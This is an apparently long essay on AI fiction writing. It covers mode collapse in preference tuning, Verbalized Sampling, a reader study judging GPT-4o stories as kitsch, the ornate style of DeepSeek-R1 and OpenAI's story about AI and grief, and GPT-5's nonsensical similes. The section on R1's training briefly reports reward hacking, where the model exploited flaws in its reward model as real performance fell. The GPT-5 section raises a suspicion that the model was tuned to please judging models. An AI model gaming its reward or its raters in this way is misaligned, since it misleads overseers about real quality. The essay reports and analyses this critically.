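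In the published examples, Verbalized Sampling changes the subject of the story, not just its details. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three stories about a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced one about a childhood friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star in the universe going out, and one about a DJ who collapses at his turntables mid-song.

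Verbalized Sampling changes the prose less than the setting. With another opening, "He was still in the building", the ordinary prompt produced stories about detectives in warehouses, and two of the three excerpts end with "He wasn't alone." Verbalized Sampling moved the action to a library in a storm, but the same sentence appears there too. Across the nine models tested on stories, the average score on a measure of shared word sequences fell only from 18.7 to 17.4.

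The best evidence on plot comes from a test in which human raters read pairs of DeepSeek-R1 stories on the same topic and rated how much the plots differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories from the ordinary prompt averaged 2.74, those from a plain list 2.76 and those from Verbalized Sampling 3.06. The plain list had raised this model's embedding score from 24.8 to 41.8, but readers noticed almost no difference in the plots. Much of the variety measured by that score must therefore lie outside the plot. Adding the probabilities raised the average rating by about 0.3 points. However, each average is based on 30 pairs, and 24 of those had only one rater.

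The paper's headline figure, a 25.7% improvement in human ratings, matches the result for poems, while the improvement for stories is 12%. The raters of the poems judged rhythm and imagery, and the average rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39, which is some evidence that the method can vary style as well as subject. Nothing in the method's design would push a model outside the range of human writing. If the theory is right, the prompt recovers more of what the base model learned from people.

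### What the stated probabilities mean

The probability a model writes beside a story makes sense only as an estimate of how common that kind of story is. It can't be the probability of the exact text, because any particular 200-word text has a probability of practically zero, far below a figure like 0.35.

Models can make such estimates for simple questions. Zhang and colleagues asked models to list all the US states with a probability for each, then compared those probabilities with how often the names occur in about 900 million web documents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 if every state had the same probability. The models' estimates reflected that people mention California more than Wyoming. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes similar checks on countries and programming languages, which are also closed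 lists. There is no closed list of possible frog stories, and Zhang and colleagues call their test a proof of concept on a simple task.

Other work supports the idea that a model can describe a distribution of answers better than it can sample from it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares models with human data on nine tasks. Most general-purpose models matched the human distribution more closely when they described it in a single answer than when they were sampled repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap and attributes it to post-training, based on a comparison with base models.

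For writing, the exact meaning of the number seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions on poems, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (which is low when a text is probable), and none was clearly best overall. In the writing tests, they also kept all five responses from each batch, so they never used the numbers to choose which texts to score. Asking for probabilities therefore probably works mainly as an instruction to include some improbable answers.

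Independent results for the method itself are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers to a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the valid answers with a version of Verbalized Sampling and 92.4% without it. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with it and 92.8% without. The researchers left the method out of their main experiments because it did about as well as the plain request, or worse. Both models are old, and the questions had short factual answers, for which a plain request may be enough.

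Small models may not manage the task at all. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 46 of 100 targets, all the stated probabilities were zero. At best, the method reduced the error in the model's distribution by 12%. The researchers note that this result applies only to a model of that size. None of these 2026 studies repeated the story experiment, so the evidence on plot is still the 30 pairs from DeepSeek-R1.

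### Would unbiased raters prevent the collapse?

Raters' choices can narrow a model's writing even when the raters don't prefer familiar text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows this with synonyms. Suppose the reference model calls the frog's pond "quiet" and "silent" equally often, both words are equally familiar, and raters slightly prefer "quiet", choosing it 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model writes "quiet" 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic that nearly eliminated frog stories without a moral.

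This still requires some gap in reward. If the raters split evenly, the ideal model keeps both words in their old proportions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the divergence penalty prevents collapse, because the ideal solution keeps some probability on every response the reference model could give. This guarantee is of little use for fiction, because a story without a moral that turns up once in 22,000 attempts still has some probability, but readers are very unlikely to see it.

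In practice, training may also narrow a model when two responses earn the same reward, because the model learns from samples. If it writes opening A four times as often as opening D, it receives four times as many rewards for A, which makes A even more likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and proposes scaling each response's reward by the inverse of its probability to correct it. The divergence penalty works against this feedback, but may be too weak to stop it.

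DPO has a further weakness that better raters wouldn't correct. It compares a preferred response with a rejected one, so a change that makes the same words more likely in both has almost no effect on the comparison. In experiments on 17 lines of base models, *ECHO* (2026) found that such a change could collapse a model's vocabulary while the model still ranked responses accurately.

These explanations are partly compatible. Typicality bias would create a reward gap that tends to favour conventional text, and a low β would magnify that gap. They imply different remedies, because correcting the ratings should restore much of the lost variety only if the bias is the main cause. The most direct test would be to retrain a model on corrected ratings, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

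Verbalized Sampling's own Tulu experiment suggests that raters' preference for familiar text can't account for most of the loss of variety. Variety fell from 45.4 to 20.8 during supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 during preference tuning. About 70% of the decline therefore came before preference tuning, although some of that may be due to the change from plain text to a chat prompt.

The names in Olmo 3's stories raise another difficulty. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between equally good responses but never reverses their order. Yet "Elias" is more common than "Elara" in the fiction that Olmo 3's base model learned from, and much less common in the finished model's stories. "Elara" was already ahead in the post-training stories, many of which other models had written. A preference for the familiar could have increased that lead, but the model first had to learn to favor "Elara"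 from those stories.

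## Why readers like stories they also find kitschy

Readers may simply enjoy conventional stories, though the theory behind Verbalized Sampling treats raters' preference for familiar text as a bias separate from quality. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models write kitsch because of how developers train them. In the paper's experiment, readers mostly enjoyed a model's stories more than prize-winning human ones, and many also found the model's stories kitschier.

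### Kulka's criteria

Painters and art dealers in Munich began using the word "kitsch" around 1870 for cheap artistic goods. Klinge and colleagues take their three criteria for kitsch from Tomas Kulka's *Kitsch and Art* (1996). A story GPT-4o wrote for the experiment illustrates all three. In the story, Sam, who drinks and takes pills, told his five-year-old daughter Ellie he would play with her later, and a car killed her in the street. Two months after her death, he sits alone with a bottle of whiskey and her stuffed lion.

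Kitsch needs a subject that arouses stock emotions, which most people share and feel without reflection. Kulka remarks that a painter would struggle to make kitsch out of a washing machine or to avoid it when painting a kitten. GPT-4o's story describes Ellie as "a tiny whirlwind of giggles and golden curls", so readers pity her father before they know anything particular about her.

Readers must also recognize the subject at once, which requires technical competence and a conventional style. Sam sits in a dark room with streetlight coming through the blinds, and anyone who has watched a few films recognizes this kind of scene.

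Finally, kitsch adds little to what people already associate with its subject, and so has little artistic value. Sam's story ends with "a flicker of resolve" and the thought that he could honour Ellie's memory by changing. The human story on the same premise is less predictable. Its drunken father screams his daughter's name in a playground while other parents scoop up their children, so readers also see him as a threat.

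*A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art*, an earlier paper by Ortlieb and Carbon (2019), limits kitsch to subjects with a positive emotional charge and says that it avoids death and loss, so Sam's story would not count as kitsch. But Kulka's examples include children in tears, and Klinge and colleagues gave their readers a definition that allowed sadness that comes from love.

### Do likely words make kitsch?

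Klinge and colleagues give three reasons to expect kitsch from a language model: it has no artistic intention, next-token training makes its style conventional, and RLHF tunes it for mass appeal.

They overstate the effect of next-token training when they say that it makes stylistically innovative text unlikely and that cutting off improbable tokens can make such text impossible. An ideal base model produces rare kinds of prose as often as they occur in its training text, and an unusual opening makes an unusual continuation more likely. Next-token training therefore implies only that a request without further detail will usually get ordinary prose, and that common emotions will appear more often than subtle ones.

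Real base models may fall short of this ideal. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 models continue published and workshop stories one sentence at a time, then used each model to measure the surprise (average −log *P* per token) of its own sentence and the human writer's. The writers' sentences were 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the models' own for base models and 2.0 to 3.9 times for instruction-tuned models, although tuning didn't significantly widen the gap for Llama or Mistral.

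This doesn't necessarily mean that the authors were more adventurous. If *P* is the model's distribution over sentences and *Q* is the authors', the expected surprise is

$$\text{model's own text: } H(P)\qquad\text{authors' text: } H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where *H* is entropy and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The authors' text can score higher because the authors vary more, or only because the model predicts them badly. Sui added two measures meant to cancel the model's advantage on its own text. One still showed a gap for every model, but the other pointed the opposite way for six of the eleven base models on New Yorker stories.

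Surprising prose isn't necessarily better, either. Sui scored quality with a program trained on experts' preferences, and the scores' average correlation with surprise was only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models' text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, by raising the temperature or by selecting from its ordinary output. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. In one, a river is described as having vanished centuries ago, but another line says it "must've gotten erased".

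A better argument against next-token training concerns planning. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (*Roll the dice & look before you leap*, 2025) designed small algorithmic tasks that require a model to settle on a new connection or pattern before it starts writing, as a person does with a pun. Models trained to predict one token at a time memorized too much, while models trained to predict several at once gave more varied and original answers. The tasks are very far from fiction, but the results suggest a limit on originality unrelated to a preference for common words. They also count against Klinge and colleagues' view that it is hard to imagine a training method that would fix the problem.

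### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The argument from intention is that a model has no inner life and nothing to communicate, so any art it produces is false. The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further in 1982, writing that "marks produced by chance are not words at all but only resemble them", and used computer-generated text as an example. On their view, Sam's story couldn't be kitsch because it wouldn't be a story.

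*AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of Google's NotebookLM, points out that critics have long disagreed about whether to study the author's intention, the historical context, the text itself or the reader's response, and that a machine-written text lacks only the author's intention.

Intention may help decide whether something is art, but it doesn't explain why a passage reads as kitsch. Sam's story would have the same golden curls and hopeful ending if a person had written it word for word. Kulka's last criterion concerns what a work adds to people's associations, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote it. If a lack of intention were enough to make a story kitsch, every story by a model would be kitsch by definition, however strange or difficult, and there would be no need to ask readers.

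### Ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues chose ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash-fiction competition, making sure some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o summarized the theme of each in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. Paid online readers saw the two stories side by side, without titles or authors, and chose the kitschier one.

In a pilot with 60 participants, 50.7% of 485 votes went to the model's story. The overall vote was almost even, but participants' choices differed by how they defined kitsch. Those who associated it with emotional manipulation mostly chose the model's story, while those who took it to mean bad art mostly chose the human one.

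In the main study, 101 new participants each picked one of four definitions of kitsch and used it to choose the kitschier story in five pairs. They also said which story in each pair they had enjoyed more. The figures in the first column of results are percentages of votes, not people. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a reader enjoyed the model's story more, depending on which story that reader had called kitschier.

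| Kitsch means | People | Model's story kitschier | Enjoyed model's story more, if human story kitschier | Enjoyed model's story more, if model's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Readers called the model's story kitschier in 59.5% of the 505 votes, but that figure depends on how many people happened to pick each definition of kitsch, so the separate rows are more informative. Readers found GPT-4o's stories more sentimental and easier to follow than the prize-winners, but not worse written. For the "bad art" group, the kitsch vote was nearly the reverse of the enjoyment vote, so it adds little information.

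Readers chose the model's story as the more enjoyable one in 67% of all votes, and the share ranged from roughly 60% to 72% across groups. The paper gives a confidence interval of 62.6% to 71.0%. This is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the votes as independent when they came from 101 people and only ten pairs of stories.

The method may also have made the model's stories more sentimental. GPT-4o's summary of the playground story begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", so the instructions already contained the stock emotion. A neutral list of events might have led to a less sentimental story.

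The "kitschier" finding is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Schmalzried's *The Antinomy of Kitsch* distinguishes being kitsch, which rules out being art, from being kitschy, which a work of art can be. The readers only compared how kitschy the stories were and weren't asked about artistic value. Klinge and colleagues consider GPT-4o representative of language models in general, but it dates from 2024, and testing one model with one prompt can't establish that.

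### Why easy stories please

Psychologists explain part of kitsch's appeal through processing fluency, the ease with which people perceive and understand something. According to the original theory, this ease feels good, and people attribute the feeling to the object. This seems to apply to language as well as pictures. In the brain-imaging study *Old Proverbs in New Skins*, participants rated familiar proverbs as more beautiful than altered ones.

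One of the theory's originators has since revised it. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) argue in *Fluency, prediction and motivation* that the effect of ease depends on what people expect and want. People like an androgynous face when they only have to spot faces, but dislike it when they have to sort faces into male and female. Similarly, a reader who wants comfort may enjoy Sam's story, while one who wants a puzzle may find it dull.

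Liking can also come from effort. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, showed abstract pictures to 424 people and asked some of them to think hard about a title for each. People found pictures more pleasing when they were easy to take in from the start, and became interested in difficult pictures that got easier as they worked on them. Asking readers which story they "enjoyed more" probably measures pleasure better than interest.

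The kitsch study's conditions favoured stories that are easy to read. Participants took about 22 minutes on average to read ten stories and answer the questions, which left little time for rereading. They were instructed to answer spontaneously and were allowed to vote before finishing a story.

Readers might like a kitschy story less if they reread it. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) repeatedly showed people paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose work critics deride as kitsch, and by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Repeated viewing lowered people's liking for the Kinkade paintings but not for the Millais paintings. This experiment used only two painters, and nobody in the kitsch study read the stories twice, so whether the same happens with fiction is untested here.

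None of this proves that enjoying kitsch is a mistake. Ortlieb and Carbon link kitsch to a need for security and challenging art to a need for autonomy. They also cite the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw contempt for easy pleasures as a way for educated people to set themselves apart. A reader could accept that Sam's story adds nothing new and still value it for the comfort it gives.

### What a reward model would learn

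A reward model is trained only on raters' choices, so it can't separate pleasure from artistic value unless those choices reflect the difference. Suppose a reference model writes stories like GPT-4o's and stories like the prize-winners' equally often. If raters preferred the GPT-4o kind 67% of the time, fully optimized RLHF with β = 0.1 would produce a model that writes the prize-winning kind only about once in 1,200 stories.

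These readers may have reported their enjoyment accurately, so this can happen without any rater making an error. If they did, correcting the ratings for typicality bias would override what the readers wanted. To reward something other than immediate pleasure, developers would have to ask readers a different question, such as which story they still think about a week later.

Average ratings also hide disagreement. In *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), 58 readers, most with a background in literature or writing, ranked four endings for each of 25 Japanese stories. Endings an author produced with GPT-4 had the highest average score, 145.0, compared with 139.6 for purely human endings, but the difference could be due to chance. The human endings drew both the strongest enthusiasm and the harshest criticism. In focus groups with seven of the readers, participants described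 the collaborative endings as polished and safe but not very original.

Klinge and colleagues go too far when they call the enjoyment ratings "a testament to the success of RLHF". They compared GPT-4o only with human writers, not with its own base model, so they can't tell which stage of training made its stories appealing or kitschy.

Some of the conventionality may come from SFT, before preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini had versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr write stories at each stage of training, and measured how hard the text was for a base model from the other family to predict. This measure fell by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr at SFT, and DPO did not lower it further. But predictable wording is not necessarily kitschy. To test whether preference tuning makes stories kitschier, researchers would have to show readers stories from the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model and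 ask separately about sentimentality, enjoyment and artistic value.

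## The ornate style of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's unreleased fiction model

GPT-4o's story about Sam is plain and easy to follow, but in early 2025 two other models became known for fiction crowded with metaphors. One was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January. DeepSeek designed it for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), but users soon tried it on stories. The other was a creative writing model that OpenAI didn't release, and the public knows it through a single story.

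### A story about AI and grief

On March 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a 1,200-word AI-written story on X along with his prompt: "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. Altman said this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him.

The narrator is a language model. A woman named Mila has lost a man named Kai, and she gives the narrator his texts and emails so that it can answer as he would have. Her visits become rarer over some months, then stop. The narrator repeatedly interrupts the story to say that it invented both characters because someone asked for a story. In a passage about fine-tuning, it describes engineers removing odd associations from its parameters and says, "They don't tell you what they take."

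Two days later, The Guardian published the novelist Jeanette Winterson's *OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (2025). Winterson thinks of AI as "alternative intelligence" and argues that its capacity to be "other" is what humanity needs, because human thinking is heading towards planetary collapse or global war. Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* also quotes her argument that machines can't feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like", and that the beauty of the story is in its "understanding of its lack of understanding".

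These claims don't fit together well. If a machine has learned from human writing what feelings are like, its account of grief is a human one, so it isn't evidence of otherness. Winterson could reply that the otherness lies in the narrator's awareness of what it lacks. But the model could have learned to express that awareness from human stories about machines.

The novelist Lincoln Michel, in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* (2025), complains that Winterson hardly discusses the story itself. He read the story as he would a student's work and found one idea repeated in different metaphors, with details that seemed random, such as the marigolds Kai plants, which could be any other flower. Max Norman, in The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* (2025), called the story a pastiche. Other readers were moved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *They Took MY Job?* (2025), which reprints the story, quotes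 the software writer Patrick McKenzie, who thought giants of the genre would envy the line about what the engineers take. Michel also liked that passage, one of the few places where the prose becomes plain.

All these readers knew that a machine had written the story. Michel argues that nobody would have paid attention to it under a human name, and he concedes that he too probably projects his biases onto such texts. The kitsch experiment is better evidence of what readers like because it hid who the authors were.

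### What the two models' prose has in common

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared the story with R1's fiction in a post called *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. The title is a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and nostalgebraist also borrowed Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick", for a flashy effect that catches the reader's attention at once. The two models get their eyeball kicks in similar ways:

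| Habit | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Joining something abstract to something concrete | A "jar of Sam's laughter" breaks | Emotions are "dyed and draped over sentences" |
| Making objects or ideas behave like people | A toaster giggles | Absence and latency "drink tea in empty kitchens" |
| Reusing a small stock of images | A shadow coils "like a serpent made of smoke" | "Echo", "hum" and "pulse" each appear twice |

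Another critic, Coagulopath, estimated that R1 relies on 20 to 30 generic images, such as shadows, whispers and heartbeats.

R1's laughter story shows how the method works. After the jar breaks, the sound has "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". The laughter is also "ripe with fireflies and porch wine", and it seeps into the cracks, fermenting. Storing a person's laughter is a good idea for a story about loss, and a puddle suits a broken jar. But within two sentences the laughter is a liquid, a resin, a fruit and a wine. Ripening and fermenting are slow, and the jar has only just broken. Each image suggests summer or the passing of time, but together they don't form a picture, and a reader could remove any of them without changing the plot.

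According to nostalgebraist, these habits persist when R1 imitates Dickens or Joyce, which would make them more than a default style. This is a critic's observation from selected examples rather than a count.

The evidence that the two models share a style is weaker for OpenAI's model. Altman chose the story, nobody outside the company knows how many others he rejected, and the prompt asked for literary writing. Mowshowitz links to R1's response to the same prompt, which he found clearly worse in most respects.

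At least two other models overuse figures of speech when they imitate deliberately bad writing. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) studied sentences from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, in which people compete to write the worst opening line for a novel. Imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b exaggerated the entrants' use of simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia. The contest invites overwriting, though, so the result doesn't show how these models write when asked for an ordinary story.

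### Why "average" is the wrong word

R1 keeps returning to the same unusual style. Hardly anyone writes about jars of laughter, and most web pages contain no metaphors of this sort, so a model that averaged human prose, or always chose the most common kind, would not write this way.

Some developers now treat bland and overwrought prose as separate faults. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, uses a scoring guide with one penalty for generic prose that could fit any story and another for overwrought prose. The second penalty applies to dense figurative language even if each figure is well made, because readers tire of prose with no plain sentences.

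Zhang and colleagues' proposed cause, raters' preference for familiar text, doesn't easily explain an ornate style, because that preference makes rare text rarer. If the style was rare to begin with, training would have to reward it separately or include examples for the model to imitate.

A modest reward for ornate prose would be enough to make it the dominant style. Suppose 1% of a reference model's stories are ornate, and raters choose an ornate story over a plain one two times out of three. With β = 0.1, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds of an ornate story by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, raising the share of ornate stories to 91%. The starting share may be much higher when the prompt asks for "literary" fiction, since amateurs trying to sound literary often write this way. In that case, the preference for familiar text could favor the ornate style after all.

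### Cheap effects and taste

Both companies may have rewarded a naive idea of literary quality. The blogger Scott Alexander developed this explanation on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, as part of a theory of taste. He argues that some effects are easy to produce and please almost everyone at first, but irritate people who have seen them many times. He defines bad taste as the overuse of these effects, which good taste avoids so that readers can notice subtler patterns.

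On this account, a model with limited ability and a strong incentive to please will use the easiest effects, which require only memorizing a few dozen impressive words and a template for joining objects to abstractions. Alexander compares this to an essay by a Kenyan writer whose teachers drilled pupils in lists of "wow words" to impress examiners. Under pressure to sound clever in a formal, learned English, the pupils also developed a recognizable style.

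Alexander isn't sure that refined taste makes people better off. He writes that his small daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. He argues that if artists gave up every easy effect, only a few geniuses could make anything good and only a few connoisseurs could enjoy it. His theory can explain why experienced readers dislike R1's prose without implying that other readers are wrong to like it.

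If the theory is right, R1's stories should lose their appeal as people read more of them, much as people liked Thomas Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. Alexander cites no experiment that tests this, but researchers could have two groups rate the same R1 story, one after reading only that story and the other after reading twenty.

Alexander thinks the line about dyed and draped emotions basically makes sense and grates only through repetition. Michel says the sentences stop making sense when read closely, an objection that applies to the first story a person reads as much as the twentieth. He points out that the same passage also compares the story to a spell, scaffolding and a frame held together with nails, so the reader has to imagine sorcery, building and tailoring at once.

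Michel is less convincing on the much-praised line "Grief, as I've learned, is a delta." He takes "delta" in its mathematical sense and asks what there is to love about grief being a difference. But the rest of the sentence specifies the difference as one between the world as the narrator had weighted it and the world as it now is. The comparison is apt, because a bereaved person keeps expecting someone who no longer comes, and a language model learns from the gap between its predictions and the actual text. The narrator then blurs the comparison again by adding, "I am all deltas."

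### Checking the explanation against R1's training

Alexander assumes that R1 was a small model, even for early 2025, and that minimally trained people rated its writing. DeepSeek has published enough about R1's training to check both assumptions.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. R1 could reasonably be called small only by its active parameters, so its size alone is weak evidence that it lacked the capacity for anything better than easy effects.

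DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose the better answer in each pair. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 judged every pair four times with the answers in random order, and that DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, then to look for answers that were helpful, relevant and concise, and to consider creativity and novelty "when needed". Human taste could still have influenced V3's choices indirectly through its own post-training.

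A language model may judge stories as naively as an untrained person does. Models have also given high marks to literary nonsense, so V3 may well have preferred ornate stories. To find out, someone would have to ask V3 to choose between plain and ornate stories of similar quality.

R1's training algorithm could have turned even a slight preference into a strong push. For each prompt, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and the algorithm compares the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of answer *i* with the rest of the group:

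$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive *A<sub>i</sub>* makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 15 plain frog stories each score 3.0 and one ornate story scores 3.1. The ornate story's *A<sub>i</sub>* is about 3.9, and it would be the same if the story had scored 13, because dividing by the standard deviation (std) cancels the size of the gap. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, which would weaken the effect of a small preference.

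Little else kept the model close to its earlier style. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1 every 400 steps. It kept most of these settings for the second stage, which introduced the preference reward. DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model. In one published example, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

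The style may also come from supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. About 178,000 of these were general examples, which covered creative writing among other tasks and included part of V3's training data. The supplement prints one of the writing examples, a comic poem that has to end with the words "was tentacles all along". In its reasoning before the poem, the model suggests words like "shadows" and "mystery". The poem then opens with creeping shadows and has a mystery that "whispered". So at least one example that R1 learned to imitate contained two of the stock images on Coagulopath's list. One comic poem can't show how common these images were in the training data, and it is very different from R1's prose about grief.

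Shared training data could explain why the two companies' models use the same images. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model, which it also used to make R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Both companies' models presumably also learned from much of the same human fiction. However, shared data doesn't explain why the models use these images so heavily, unless their base models already do so when asked for literary prose. Researchers could test this on V3's base model, which is public.

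OpenAI hasn't described how it trained its model, so Alexander's guess that it used RLHF is reasonable but can't be checked. OpenAI could also have borrowed methods from DeepSeek, which had published them two months before Altman's post.

### The machine narrator

Fiction with machine narrators is an established genre. A starship's artificial mind narrates Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), and a robot companion narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Jim Phelan, who directs Project Narrative at Ohio State University, discussed OpenAI's story with the narrative theorist Stefan Iversen on the project's podcast. Iversen found three levels in the story, a classic structure for metafiction: Mila grieves for Kai, a machine "I" tells a human "you" about them, and someone outside both levels gave the machine its instructions.

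The narrator defines itself mostly by contrast with "you", the reader, who has a heart and collects griefs like stones. The narrator has logs and weights, but no kitchen or sense of smell. Iversen calls a being that worries about not existing "a fairly classic AI trope", though he thinks the story makes a fairly decent attempt at imagining a voice that has all the words in the world but no existence. Both critics felt that constant reminders that the story was invented kept Mila and Kai from becoming people, which left the narrator's grief with nothing to mirror.

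The story therefore partly succeeds in depicting a non-human voice, but it does less with its narrator's perception than Ishiguro does. When Klara looks at a confusing scene, her field of vision breaks up into boxes, so readers learn what she is from how she sees. OpenAI's narrator perceives almost nothing and instead tells readers directly what it is.

Little evidence suggests that the style is statistically non-human. None of these critics compared either model's prose with a broad range of human writing. Human writers, including Ginsberg, have used each of the techniques. Michel says he might have taken the author for an undergraduate who had read a lot of Reddit posts and perhaps one David Foster Wallace collection.

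The narrator's best-known description of itself, "a democracy of ghosts", comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957), as Norman and Iversen both note. Nabokov writes of his hero, an émigré professor, "He did believe, dimly, in a democracy of ghosts." Pnin has just been remembering a woman he loved in his youth, whom the Nazis murdered, and he imagines the dead forming committees to look after the living. The model very probably learned the phrase from the novel or from someone quoting it, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

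In OpenAI's story the ghosts are the many writers whose words determine the narrator's replies, which is a new and clever use of the phrase. It fits a base model, in which writers count roughly in proportion to the text they left, better than a tuned model, whose replies also depend on the developers' rewards. The critic Michelle Santiago Cortes, writing in ArtReview, expects good writing to include some intentional dialogue with its influences. A human author might have wanted readers to compare Mila's lost love with Pnin's, but nothing else in the story points to the novel.

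The strongest claim for the story came from roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee who ran the creative-writing project. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, roon called it true "AI art" because it tries to inhabit a machine's mind and express its inner life. On this view, the story is told from the model's own standpoint. But the prompt asked for a story about AI, and even an accurate remark, such as the one about flattening back into probability distributions, could come from explanations of language models in the training data.

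Some of the narrator's other remarks about itself are contradictory or probably invented. It says that it forgets everything between sessions, yet as Phelan notes, it also remembers months of Mila's visits. It claims that fine-tuning removed its memory of what selenium tastes like, but says in the same sentence that selenium tastes of rubber bands. It also mentions that a technician once described the smell of the server room, which is almost certainly invented. These details make sense in a story about a machine, but they are useless as a model's account of itself.

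One line might reveal something about the model's situation. The narrator lists its instructions as "be metafictional, be literary, be about AI and grief, and above all, be original", but Altman didn't ask for originality in his prompt. Iversen infers that OpenAI had given the model further instructions that the public can't see. Phelan suggests instead that the model treated originality as part of being literary. The model could also have invented the instruction, as it invented the technician. If Iversen is right, the line reflects how OpenAI set up the model, but repeating a hidden instruction isn't the same as expressing a point of view.

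## GPT-5 and literary nonsense that models rate highly

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after Altman posted the story about grief. That same month, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, reported that GPT-5's fiction contained sentences that sounded literary but made no sense. He also found that language models praised such prose, and he suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to please other models. The evidence for that suspicion is much weaker than for his two findings.

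### Counting the teeth of a language

In Heilig's best-known example, a story's narrator is about to make a recording and adjusts the pop filter as if to politely count "the German language's teeth". A pop filter is a screen that shields a microphone from bursts of breath.

Each part of the sentence has some link to the next. A pop filter stands in front of a mouth, a mouth contains teeth, and people speak German with their mouths. Many languages also use one word for both "tongue" and "language", which makes it easier to imagine a language with teeth. But the simile fails because adjusting a pop filter is nothing like counting. The teeth would also belong to the speaker, not to German. The sentence gives no reason to count them and doesn't indicate who would be offended by a less polite count.

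A generous reader can still make sense of it, but only by inventing an explanation. German has a reputation for harsh consonants, so perhaps the language bites, and the narrator inspects its mouth as a buyer inspects a horse's. The same reader could invent a similar explanation for "count the German language's ribs".

GPT-5 can write better similes. In a different story that a user requested, the narrator protests to a machine that plans to "adjust" his brother and feels "like an insect yelling at a microscope". Replacing the microscope with a telescope would ruin the simile, because the insect has to be the thing under examination. Heilig chose his examples to illustrate a fault, so they don't show how often GPT-5 writes the worse kind of simile.

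### Marks out of ten

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP article published in The Star, describes Heilig's rating experiment. Heilig began with three flat sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He had GPT models rate each version out of 10 for literary quality and repeated the tests many times.

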